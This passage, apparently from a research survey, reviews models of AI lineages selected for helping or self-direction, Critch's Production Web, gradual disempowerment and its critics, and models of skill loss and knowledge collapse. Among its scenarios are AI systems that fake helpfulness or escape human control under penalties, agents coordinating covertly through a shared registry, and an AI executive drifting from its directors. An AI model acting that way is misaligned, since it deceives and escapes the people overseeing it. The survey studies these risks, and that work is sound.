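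People sometimes bring back a system they favour. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025 and restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some users had asked for more time to move their work to other models and said they preferred GPT-4o. But The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that the model was known for its people-pleasing style. If users ask for the systems that please them, a flattering system may be rescued as easily as a useful one, and the accuracy of targeting could be close to chance. The case shows that such loyalty exists, but it doesn't measure s, because restoring the model was a business decision rather than a rescue after a failure.

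### Rewards that cover the cost

People can also reward copies in normal generations, with money, data or hardware. Let B be the reward to a copy that people choose, as a fraction of what a self-directed copy produces. A helpful copy receives the reward with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so helping brings in r × B more on average. Selection favours helping all the time if

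r × B ≥ c

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule for animals that help their relatives. Targeting accuracy takes the place of relatedness, because it determines how reliably the benefit returns to copies that share the helpful policy. With s = 0.9 and c = 0.05, a reward of 6.25% is enough for selection to favour helping.

When a lineage also needs insurance against failures, smaller rewards have a large effect. In the example, a 3% reward raises the selected share from 28% to 65%, and a reward of about 4% raises it to 100%. At a targeting accuracy of 60%, though, rewards alone would have to reach 25% to offset the same loss, because self-directed copies would collect so many of them.

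### How the protection fails

Lo and Zhao show three ways for helpfulness to disappear after selection has favoured it. One is for a lineage to learn to repair itself. In the example, a copy that gives up 5% of its resources to help people adds 0.8 expected copies after a failure, or 0.16 for each 1% given up. If spending 1% on backups and spare servers would add more than 0.16, selection favours spending the whole insurance budget on self-repair, and the share of copies that help people falls from 28% to zero in one step. The lineage still gives up about 1.4% of its resources for protection, but none of it goes to people.

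Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a limited number of copies after a failure, the human capacity available per copy shrinks as the population grows. Suppose self-repair starts at a tenth of human capacity per copy, which gives a selected share of 16%. When the AI population doubles, self-repair becomes a fifth of human capacity per copy and the selected share falls to 3%. The selected share reaches zero when the population is about 2.3 times its original size.

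That loss is permanent if AI can keep growing without human help, because the population eventually stays too large for selection to favour helping. Otherwise, failures keep cutting the population back, and in Lo and Zhao's simulation helpfulness returned each time. Dilution also matters less for some kinds of repair. When an engineer fixes a fault in a model's weights, the fix applies to every copy, however many there are.

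The remaining danger is that people leave it to others to judge AI systems. Judging takes time and money, but helpful AI may benefit everyone, including those who restore systems at random, which would make targeted restoration a public good.

If people who judge are right 90% of the time and everyone else restores at random, more than 69% of people must judge before selection favours any help from AI in the example. When 80% of people judge, the selected share is 12%. Lo and Zhao assume that whether a person judges is heritable, and that judging slightly reduces the growth of the type that does it. Judging therefore always dies out when everyone shares the benefits equally, and helpful AI dies out too.

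Judging can survive if the people who do it keep some extra benefit for themselves, but only if enough people judge at the start. Suppose judging reduces people's growth by 1% per human generation, and their extra benefit would be 10% if AI always helped. Judging then has a net benefit only when AI helps more than 10% of the time, which requires about 78% of people to judge. Judging spreads to everyone if it starts above that share and otherwise disappears. If AI's influence on people's lives grows quickly, the extra benefit grows too and the necessary starting share falls.

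The reasoning about free riding is sound, and Bashir and colleagues found something similar among users who stop checking products once most are safe. Selection among heritable human types is a much weaker part of the argument, because it would take many generations of 25 to 30 years each, while people can change their habits in a week. Societies have also long paid for public goods through taxes. A publicly funded evaluator could supply accurate judgements even if almost nobody else did, provided that those who control computing power acted on them.

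### When some help is too little

Selection could favour some helpfulness and still leave people in decline. To study this, Lo and Zhao add an equation for the growth of the human population:

human growth = growth without AI + influence × (helpful share × benefit − self-directed share × harm)

Influence rises with the number of AI copies per person. If it has no upper limit, people's own growth eventually becomes negligible beside it, and the population can keep growing only if the helpful share is above

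required share = harm / (benefit + harm)

If influence does have a limit, people's own growth offsets part of the harm and the required share is lower.

If helpful activity does twice as much good as the same amount of self-directed activity does harm, the required share of helpful activity is one third. In the earlier example, with self-repair at a tenth of human capacity, selection favours AI systems that spend only 16% of their time helping. Even without human support, the AI population would keep growing by about 5% in each of its short generations, far faster than the human population can. Because 16% is below the required share, the human population would shrink towards zero, even though AI systems still performed some useful services. If helpful activity did nine times as much good as self-directed activity did harm, the required share would be 10% and both populations would grow.

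People are safer when AI can't repair itself at all. As the human population falls, people can restore fewer AI systems, so each failure destroys more of them. Lo and Zhao prove that in this case AI can't drive the human population to zero, so long as AI's influence has a limit. In one simulation, AI helped people 20% of the time, less than the 32% they needed. The human population fell, the AI population collapsed, people recovered, and AI began to grow again. Butler was right to the extent that AI's dependence on people protects them from extinction, but a decline like this one is hardly kind treatment.

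Chance matters when AI can repair itself and a larger human population has more capacity to restore it. More people then make AI more helpful, and more helpful AI increases the human population, but a decline in either can also reduce the other. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, with the share of helpful AI below the required level. In 52% of them, human population growth raised the share above that level within ten human generations. One successful run had five failures in the first human generation, while a run in which people died out had only one. The early failures held back the AI population and gave the human population time to grow.

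Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 random combinations of failure rates, costs, targeting accuracy and required shares, with no self-repair. The selected share exceeded the required share in only 2.4% of them. That figure rose to 36% when people also gave a 20% reward, and to 99.7% when Lo and Zhao shifted all four ranges in people's favour. The ranges are illustrative, so these percentages are not probabilities of survival. The results suggest that rescue alone is a weak incentive and that regular rewards are a much stronger one.

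### Penalties and the end of control

People currently have more direct influence, because they decide which systems to run. In the model, they can penalise a system they judge to be self-directed by cutting the number of copies it produces. A weak penalty fails because a system loses less by ignoring it than by helping people. A very strong penalty can also fail, because evaluators sometimes punish helpful systems by mistake.

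Suppose that helping reduces an AI system's growth by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15% and escaping human control by 20%, and that evaluators are wrong one time in ten. Under a 90% penalty, helping and mistaken punishments leave an honest helper with only about 82% of its potential growth. A faker keeps 85%, so selection favours faking. Selection favours real helpfulness only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. More accurate evaluation widens this range at both ends, so improving accuracy is better than increasing the penalty.

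Once controls end, selection favours whatever the remaining human responses reward. If people then restore systems at random, and helping reduces a system's reproduction by 5% per generation, a lineage that always helps will shrink relative to a self-directed one. After 50 AI generations, or about one human generation, the ratio of their sizes will be about 8% of what it was at the start.

The decline is much slower if people keep favouring helpful systems. In three such simulated cases, AI helped at least 87% of the time on average during the first human generation after controls ended, so people living then would have had good reason to think the problem was solved. In the long run it helped 48%, 38% and 20% of the time, and the last figure was too low for people to survive.

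Training can undo good conduct in a similar way. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that learns from human responses when to finish a task and when to follow a rule instead. Later training that rewards only finished tasks pushes the agent back towards ignoring the rule. An agent with more experience of people takes more of this training to reverse completely, but it can start breaking the rule well before then. An agent that remembers only its recent experience is easier to reverse.

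### Copies that act together

Lo and Zhao's mixed policy works only if copies act independently, so that some copies in a lineage have helped people when a failure occurs. If every copy takes the same action in a given generation, the lineage cannot spread its risk, and selection favours either always helping or never helping, except in exact ties.

In the main example, coordination between copies reduces the rate of helping from 28% to zero, because a lineage that always helps grows more slowly than one that never does. With no self-repair, selection would favour helping only if people's targeting accuracy were above about 92.5%. At 95%, coordinated copies would help all the time, whereas independent copies would help only 35% of the time. Even with perfect judgement, coordinated copies stop helping once self-repair is above about 9% of human capacity, compared with 41% for independent copies.

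Real copies seem to fall between these extremes. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models (2026)* found that models from the same family coordinate better than mixed groups because their answers vary less. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents (2026)* reports that agents with a shared place to write can coordinate through it without being told to, or told that it is shared. The OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 also coordinated this way. According to Brennan and colleagues, about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments used a software registry as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

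Copies of an AI system may still behave differently simply because they have different tasks, and that could provide some of the variety that hedging requires. But agents that can talk to each other could agree to help people only when a failure seemed likely, a possibility the model rules out.

The model also assumes that people restore copies one at a time, according to what each copy did. When OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, it restored the model as a whole rather than selecting the most useful copies. A developer recovering from a real failure would probably do the same with its most profitable model. If people restore either a whole lineage or none of it, helping some of the time no longer guarantees that some copies survive.

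### Time, chance and the human population

Average log growth predicts which lineage wins in the long run, but that may take a very long time. With a 2% chance of failure per generation, there is a 67% chance of no failure in the first 20 generations, which take between five and 20 years. If no failure occurs, the lineage that never helps ends that period about a third larger than the mixed one. Developers may have made decisions based on that evidence long before the hedge proves useful.

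The rule is also less reliable for small populations. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations that began with 100 individuals. Those with higher long-run growth, by Lo and Zhao's measure, were not always more likely to survive, and the best strategy depended on the number of generations counted. A lineage of millions of copies is less likely to die out by chance, but a market with only a few model families has few lineages.

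Slow adjustment is also a problem for the results on human survival, most of which assume that AI behaviour moves immediately to the share that selection favours. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of the period after controls end, getting close to that share took a median of 12 to 45 human generations, or at least three centuries. Much else would change in that time, including the failure rate and the people doing the judging. Lo and Zhao acknowledge this problem, and also that nobody has a record of past failures from which to estimate p.

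The equation for human growth is the least well-supported part of the model. Lo and Zhao did not derive it from how people produce, consume or share resources. It assumes that an AI system's work for its own growth harms people, and the prediction that people may die out depends on this assumption. If such work did no harm, the required share would be zero and people would survive however little AI helped them. A system that competes with people for electricity and land might well harm them, but one that funds its growth by translating documents might not, and the equation treats both as harmful.

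The equation also ties human welfare to population size, although people can become richer while having fewer children. And because it only counts people, it can't capture the process that *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them.

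## How competition can take control from people without anyone choosing it

People could lose control of their future without becoming fewer or poorer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people no longer have meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they have no realistic way to get it back. Fully automating a company would therefore not meet these conditions if its owners could still replace the AI and change the company's course. But people could lose their influence even while officials kept their titles and went on signing documents, if those officials no longer made the decisions.

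### Processes that don't depend on who carries them out

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, uses the example of a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because anyone could be the person in front who chooses the route. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere.

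Critch thinks some dangers from AI work in the same way. Shutting down one company's system achieves little if a rival takes over its business. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made a similar point about structural risk, but Critch adds that a control loop keeps such a process on course by correcting departures from its path. Competition can act as a control loop in a market, because a company that automates too little loses business until it automates more or closes.

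### The Production Web

Critch illustrates the idea with a story in which several technology companies sell software that studies a business's cash flow, workflows and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can run their teams directly and even settle disputes. Companies that rely on it heavily outcompete the others, so the others have to do the same.

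Automated companies negotiate faster, and they increasingly trade with one another. Mining, construction and energy companies link up with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, until the group needs nothing from other companies. One company in the group then develops software that does engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have no human workers, though the former staff received generous retirement packages.

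At first people benefit from very cheap goods. But human-run banks are too slow for the automated companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave regulators without a paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Competition law is little help because it is designed to prevent harm to consumers, and prices are falling. By the time people agree that the companies' aims threaten human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies go on to use up resources that people need but machines don't, including farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

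Critch tells the story two more times with different details but the same ending. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In the other, some banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their own rules or fall behind.

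The three versions illustrate how an outcome can be the same regardless of who does what, but they can't show that real economies behave this way. They assume that businesses quickly adopt whatever is most efficient. One reader objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may resist automation.

### Why an automated company would fail its owners

Critics in the discussion under the post raised a more serious objection. If a company's AI served the shareholders, it would automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as they do, but it would use the proceeds for the shareholders. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work hard to secure them, because the shareholders would want to live. On this view, competition alone can't cause the disaster, because the AI would also have to fail to do what its owners want.

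A company can also look after people without being ruined. Suppose one owner reinvests 95% of their income and spends the rest, while everyone else reinvests 99%. If all investments earn the same return, this owner's share of the economy falls by only about a third while the economy grows 10,000-fold. (The critic who proposed this example put the fall at about half.) The economy would therefore have to grow enormously before a small difference in spending pushed such owners aside.

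Critch replied that companies can gradually lose their alignment with their owners. At first, an AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to hold fewer. The AI may warn that its decisions will then drift from their wishes, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all companies keep the meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does, so they all end up with an outcome they like less, as in the release game.

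The critics answered that an AI which keeps its directors happy while drifting away from what they want is simply misaligned. This part of the dispute is largely about terminology, but it affects whether researchers should work mainly on making AI reliable or on helping competitors reach agreements. Another commenter suggested that the choice also depends on how much effort the checks take.

Suppose, for example, that an AI needs an hour to make a deal, and the company stops work for 24 hours whenever the board reviews one. If the board reviews one deal in 100, the company makes 81% as many deals as an unsupervised rival. If faster AI cuts the time per deal to one minute for both companies, the same rate of review reduces that figure to 6.5%. To get back to 81%, the board could review only one deal in 6,000. The company could reduce the loss by doing other work while it waited, but a faster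 AI still increases how much the company loses from each hour of human review, even if the AI is perfectly obedient.

Critch's story also doesn't fully explain why the parts of each society that pursue production would cooperate so well that they overwhelm everyone else. A critic asked why American manufacturers would share their methods with Chinese ones, since companies that did so would lose out. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less when both would gain. His reply explains why they would trade, but not why they would cooperate better than the societies they belong to.

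### Gradual disempowerment, premise by premise

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from companies to governments and culture. They presented a version of it at a 2025 machine learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Their reasoning has four main premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people.
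2. AI offers more competitive substitutes for what people contribute.
3. Those who refuse the substitutes lose ground to those who accept them.
4. When people lose influence in one of these areas, they become weaker in the others.

If all four hold, people could lose their influence permanently without any AI system trying to seize power.

**States that live on oil.** A government that earns its money from oil depends less on taxing its citizens, so the first premise predicts that it will pay less attention to them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples of such rentier states, and predicts that governments funded by AI taxes will develop in the same way. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast a government's dependence on its citizens, even if that dependence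 may have helped create them. Oil states still need soldiers, police and officials. If AI could do those jobs, a government would need its citizens even less than an oil state does.

Machines have often replaced workers without making people unnecessary. When power looms replaced hand weavers in nineteenth-century England, mills still needed people to tend the looms, and other industries needed workers. The second premise therefore requires a new kind of technology that can also do most of the jobs displaced workers would move into. We can't tell from past inventions whether AI will do that. However, people can lose influence before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, warns that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well.

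In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike partly over AI and won limits on how studios could use it. These limits did not put any studio at a disadvantage to its main competitors, because the agreement covered them too. The third premise is therefore much stronger for a company that refuses a substitute alone than for an industry that refuses it together. But the agreement doesn't bind producers elsewhere, and the strike worked because the studios still needed writers.

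**The English kings.** David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's coauthors, asked in an interview with Robert Wiblin how kings who once owned everything became figureheads. Part of the answer fits the fourth premise. Charles I could not easily raise taxes without Parliament, which contributed to the civil war that led to his overthrow and execution. Britain's tax authority still works in the king's name, but he sets neither the taxes nor the spending. However, the kings lost their power through open conflict, including the civil war and the later overthrow of James II, and they lost it to other people who wanted it.

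Another weakness of the fourth premise is that areas of life that influence one another can protect people as well as weaken them. For example, voters can pass laws that protect their incomes, and people with secure incomes can afford to campaign. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson accepts that economies, states and cultures affect one another, but asks why healthy ones would not keep one another healthy. A downward spiral can begin only if something first does enough damage in one area to outweigh the support from the others.

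### Whether everyone loses power or only most people

Davidson thinks the argument mostly shows that a few people could end up with nearly all the power. If AI does all the work, people earn no wages, but those who own companies and land still receive income, which AI can invest for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, developers could make so many copies that competition drove those wages down to the cost of running the machines. Governments could also tax the AI systems.

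Davidson finds it even harder to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would all lose control. There are only a few dozen of them, and if their AI is truthful, it will warn them. They would need a very strong reason to keep competing until none of them had any power left. In notes he calls very rough, he guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

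Defenders of the original argument reply that ownership is less secure than it seems. Shares and land have value only while a state enforces the owner's rights. A worker who loses their savings today can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments may have no other source of income. The owner could also lose control of the money while still legally owning it, as the king did with taxes.

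These replies show how owners could lose their wealth, but not that everyone would. If a government still run by people seized the wealth, those people would gain power. For all people to lose power, AI would also have to make the government's decisions, with no official both willing and able to overrule it.

Davidson then tries to build a more convincing version. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models. The AI doesn't seek power but is somewhat unreliable, and companies that use it anyway gain an advantage. People who insist on truthful AI use it less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Others adopt beliefs that justify giving AI more control. Selection here acts on how people use AI, and it favours those who question it less. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected.

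The two outcomes might feel much the same to most people, but their remedies differ. Limits on how much power any one group can hold would help against a takeover by a few people, but would do little if every group was handing its decisions to AI.

### Resistance and its limits

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Jedlička argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment lack social mechanisms. He says they describe how each loss of influence could cause the next, but offer little detail on how people might interrupt the process. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse and treat the public as onlookers. He calls this technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own path and society has to adapt.

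People have often refused to adapt. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička also points out that today's threatened workers are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise. He expects AI to set people whose income depends on it against people who have lost work or independence.

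Jedlička also doubts that the process would be global. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States and a stronger tradition of protecting workers, while China's government keeps tight control over its companies. Fear of advanced AI could even prevent it from arriving if enough people act on that fear to change what companies build. Jedlička calls such a turning point a social singularity.

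Jedlička's examples make a smooth decline less believable, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. He acknowledges that the direct effects of the English machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes work best while employers need the strikers, and the second premise is that AI will change this. Regional differences protect people only if a cautious region can hold out, and in one of Critch's versions the cautious countries give in. Jedlička also concedes that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out.

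Other critics accept the mechanism but think it started earlier. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes institutions that come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive. They hand more decisions to AI, people lose the skills they no longer use, and eventually nobody can challenge the AI's decisions. A forum essay written in reply accepts this sequence but questions the assumption that people and institutions are in good condition when it begins.

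The essay's evidence comes from the United States. The share of adults in the lowest literacy levels rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. Literacy is only a rough guide to how well a society can notice its own problems, and evidence from one country can't establish a global pattern.

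If the essay is right, people have less time to respond than other accounts suggest, and plans that rely on an alert public are less likely to work. But the finding by Gilens and Page also weakens the first premise. The US government depended on its citizens' work and taxes throughout those years. If it still often ignored the majority, that dependence protected citizens less than the premise implies, so they have less to lose when the dependence ends.

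### Whether owners, voters or regulators could stop it

Owners have the most direct control, since they can order their companies to keep people in charge. A company that does this alone may lose business, as Critch's directors feared. Owners of competing companies could agree to do it together, but competition law often forbids agreements between rivals, so they might need a government's permission.

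Voters can act through taxes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes taxing the tokens that AI systems process, and urges governments to pass the tax while they still have a reason to care about citizens. Acting early makes sense, but the tax could also turn a country into a rentier state by making its government depend on income from AI. The tax would protect people better if the law also guaranteed them a share of the money and made that guarantee hard to repeal.

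Regulators can bind every company in a country at once, but they have difficulty with competition between countries, which drives the version of Critch's story in which banks automate. One of his critics thought countries could manage this problem because a few large powers control most of the AI industry. These powers have regulated companies and even invaded small countries over much smaller dangers, and they have avoided nuclear war with one another. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would keep loosening their control over AI this century until people died out.

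Whether governments would act in time may depend on how clear the danger is. Leaders can recognise a nuclear attack at once, and they know it could kill them. Climate change builds slowly, and countries have done much less about it than scientists advise. Gradual disempowerment would look more like climate change, since no single decision to automate would seem like the moment people lost control.

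Davidson sees the slow pace as an advantage because people could study the problem as it developed, with help from AI, and respond better than they could today. That is a reasonable case for waiting if the changes remain reversible. In the Production Web, though, people become more dependent on the companies every year, so they become less able to respond even as they learn more about the problem.

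### Whether AI that serves people well would help

AI that serves each user faithfully would remove some of the danger. It could tell directors that their company was drifting, warn leaders about the results of their rivalry and help them negotiate a way out. But a negotiated limit works only if enough competitors take part. If half of them let their AI assistants arrange a treaty and the other half refuse, the race continues. A faithful assistant may also say little about distant dangers if its user has made clear they don't want to hear about them.

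Good service can also speed up the loss of control. People check a reliable adviser less often than a careless one, so the better the advice, the more decisions the adviser effectively makes. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that even a system that can only talk gains power as its user stops second-guessing it. A developer may show before release that no single answer can do much harm, but that may stop being true as users come to trust the system.

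The effect also depends on whom the AI serves. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent disempowerment. Suppose a tax office uses an AI that faithfully pursues the office's goals. Officials may end up only approving what it proposes, and it may serve the office better than it serves citizens. If the AI instead obeyed the head of government personally, it would make that person far more powerful.

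Davidson questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. He says people are often selfish and badly informed, and compares keeping them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make important decisions. If an AI understood people's interests and pursued them more competently than they do, people might get more of what they want by letting it decide. This is a strong argument for using trustworthy AI, but it depends on people being able to tell whether the AI is trustworthy and to take the decisions back if they were wrong.

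Keeping people who can take over from AI costs money. A hospital could let AI schedule its operations and still employ people who know how to schedule them, but a rival that dismissed those people would have lower costs.

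## Formal models of handing work and decisions to AI

An organization that delegates to AI can give up a task, a skill or the power to decide. A hospital that lets AI schedule its operations has handed over a task. If its staff then forget how to schedule operations, the hospital has also lost a skill. It loses the power to decide only when nobody there can get the schedule changed. One loss can happen without the others. For example, a chief executive who never learned to program can still decide what the programmers build. Most models of delegation cover only one of these losses, so a result about jobs or skills may be weak evidence about control.

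### Why firms adopt more AI than suits them

Competing firms can adopt more AI than they would jointly choose, even if the AI does its work well. Turegeldinova, Amralinova and colleagues (2025), in *AI as a Centripetal Technology*, model firms that sell to customers with different tastes. AI makes each product cheaper to produce, but it also makes the products more alike, so customers care less about which firm they buy from.

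The following example uses the standard model of two such firms and leaves out fixed costs. A product costs 10 to make without AI and 8 with it. If neither firm uses AI, the difference between their products lets both charge 4 above cost. If both use it, they can charge only 3 above cost. When one firm adopts AI, half of this loss of difference occurs, and it affects both firms. Profits per customer in the market are then:

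| | Rival doesn't adopt AI | Rival adopts AI |
|---|---|---|
| Firm doesn't adopt AI | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Firm adopts AI | 2.5 | 1.5 |

As in the release game, each firm does better by adopting, whether or not its rival adopts, so both end up with 1.5 when they could have had 2 if neither had adopted. Each firm counts its own cost savings but ignores the damage to the other's margin.

Customers benefit because the price falls from 14 to 11, which gives them the whole cost saving of 2 and another 1 that used to be profit. Firms therefore adopt more AI than is good for them as a group, but not necessarily more than is good for society. The longer-run danger is that AI also raises fixed costs, such as computing. Turegeldinova and colleagues show that as AI improves, the market supports fewer firms, and eventually even two can't both cover their costs.

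Over-adoption follows from the assumption that products converge. That assumption has some support from a study, cited by Turegeldinova and colleagues, which found that Italian restaurants' social media posts became 2–15% less similar after the country banned ChatGPT in April 2023. The study doesn't show that the restaurants had been losing money by using ChatGPT. The assumption may also fail in some markets. In another model that Turegeldinova and colleagues cite, human creators respond to better AI by making their work more distinctive.

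### Gradual and sudden displacement

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models what happens to workers as AI improves. Each worker, human or AI, has some skill at tasks such as coding and writing, and some at coordination. Skill at coordination determines how large a team can grow before its members hinder one another.

Weakness at one task lowers a team's overall competence. A coder rated 9 at coding and 1 at writing has an overall competence of 1.8 when working alone, as does a writer with the opposite ratings. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 at each task and has an overall competence of 5. People working together can therefore outperform an AI rated 4 at both tasks, even though the AI outperforms each of them individually.

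In one example, a worker and a copy of the AI each cost 1. The best human teams have six members and produce 13.8 units per person. By the model's formula, an AI rated 4 at both tasks produces 12.2 units per copy when its coordination is 0.80, and 13.7 when it is 0.85. Just above 0.85, AI teams become cheaper than human teams. Since all the human teams have the same costs, a small improvement in the AI is enough for all twelve specialists to lose their jobs at once.

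Displacement is gradual when people and AI work better together. In a second example, the AI coordinates much better than the specialists but is rated only 3 at each task, so a firm gains by employing both. As the AI's rating rises to 3.3, the firm gradually reduces its specialists from 4.58 (the model allows fractions) to none.

In general, people lose work gradually if mixed teams outperform separate human and AI teams, and suddenly if they don't. Better AI coordination can move an economy from the first case to the second, so job losses that begin gradually can still become sudden.

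Imas and colleagues stress that these scenarios are not forecasts. They cite studies that found employment of junior workers in occupations exposed to AI fell by 8–19%, while senior employment held steady or rose. Work on freelance platforms, where people mostly work alone, also declined. Both findings fit the model, but neither tests whether employment can drop suddenly. An early estimate puts the model's coordination measure between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling a team of AI agents multiplies its output by about 1.4 to 1.6. The estimate is well below the 0.85 used in the example, but the level at which jobs disappear depends on the example's other numbers.

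The model also assumes that competition maximizes the total gain to consumers, workers and firms, so the kind of over-adoption in the previous model can't occur. This total doesn't include the skills people lose or the political influence that depends on their work, which are central to gradual disempowerment.

### Losing the skill to take over

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how people lose skills that they leave to AI. The authors are engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea. Their model follows two quantities, each between 0 and 1: human capability, H, and delegation, D, the share of tasks that people give to AI. If everyone delegates to the same extent, the equations are:

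rate of change of H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

rate of change of D = D(1 − D) × [γ(K − H) + δD]

In the first equation, people learn at a rate set by α, but only from the tasks they still do themselves, and they forget at a rate set by β. Existing skill helps them learn more, and the small term ε lets them relearn from nothing. In the second equation, K is the AI's capability. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond. They also delegate more when others do, and δ sets the strength of this effect.

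When AI does every task, people get no practice and so don't relearn lost skills. If they then stop using AI altogether, someone with half of full capability gains about 0.013 per unit of time under the paper's values (α = 0.05, ε = 0.01), while someone with none gains only 0.0005. Park and colleagues say that going from zero to half would take about 2,000 time units, but solving their equation gives about 92, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Their claim that recovery could take centuries therefore looks much too strong.

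The second equation is the more serious obstacle, because unskilled people have good reason to keep delegating. If the AI's capability is 0.9, people start taking tasks back only once their own capability exceeds 0.9. People starting from zero would need about 135 time units without AI to get there. If AI became available again sooner, delegation would start to rise again.

When K is below 1, the equations allow both lasting independence and lasting dependence, and the starting point determines which one people reach. Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people whose skills and habits varied at random. Average capability ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85, but at 0.16 when K was 0.90. From these simulations, they put the danger point at about 0.85, though it moved between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they changed the settings.

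They then required people to do some tasks unaided, with K at 0.9:

| Share of tasks done without AI | Final human capability |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

The 20% rule, equivalent to one AI-free day in a working week, leaves people with 92% more capability than no rule. But that is less than a third of full capability, so the rule doesn't preserve most of people's skill, although the paper's introduction suggests it does. People get some practice even without a rule, because the AI fails 5% of the time.

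People might use the time they save to get better at something else. Park and colleagues tested this with a two-skill version of the model and found that total capability can rise, but only while AI remains weak at the second skill.

The evidence for forgetting is stronger than the evidence for a trap. In one experiment, students who had practised with GPT-4 scored 17% lower than others on an exam without it. In another study, doctors' success at detecting growths in the bowel fell by 21% when they lost their AI assistance after 12 weeks. The paper sets one forgetting rate from each result, so the model is bound to match them. The model also fits school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation, but most of that period came before generative AI, and many other things affected schools. Park and colleagues acknowledge that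 the data support their forgetting rates but not the threshold or the trap. Testing the threshold and the trap would require following people for years after they stopped using AI.

### Losing shared knowledge

When each person makes a sensible choice to learn less, everyone can end up worse off. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish general knowledge, which a community shares, from knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for example, needs to know both how bonds work and how much risk they can personally afford. Studying teaches both, and some of what the investor learns about bonds reaches other people.

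Suppose studying takes effort equivalent to 2 units of benefit, improves a person's own decisions by 3 units, and benefits everyone else by 10 units in total. The person studies because they gain 1 unit overall. If an AI adviser tells them what suits their situation, studying may improve their decisions by only 1 more unit, so they stop. Stopping leaves them 1 unit better off than continuing, but everyone else loses 10. As general knowledge shrinks, studying also becomes less useful to the next person, because facts about one's own situation are hard to use without general knowledge.

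Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this can end in knowledge collapse, in which general knowledge falls to zero. Collapse requires that people sharply reduce their effort when its benefit falls, and that AI advice is accurate enough. At moderate accuracy, the outcome can depend on how much the community knows at the start. Above a higher accuracy threshold, knowledge collapses from any starting point. People may therefore be better off with fairly accurate advice than with very accurate advice.

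People in Park and colleagues' model lose skills they may later need, whereas those in Acemoglu and colleagues' model lose something that other people need, so even a person who never regrets using AI can contribute to the damage. Compulsory practice would preserve individual skills. For the shared loss, Acemoglu and colleagues find that better ways of sharing what people learn always help. They also consider making AI advice deliberately less accurate, which would be hard to justify to a patient or an investor who needed the best answer today.

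The complete collapse depends on the assumption that only people produce general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI produce some as well, some general knowledge remains in the collapsed state. As evidence that the process has begun, they cite falling activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and on Wikipedia pages about topics that ChatGPT handles well. These declines show that people are contributing less in public, but not that the total stock of knowledge is shrinking.

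### Who can settle a choice

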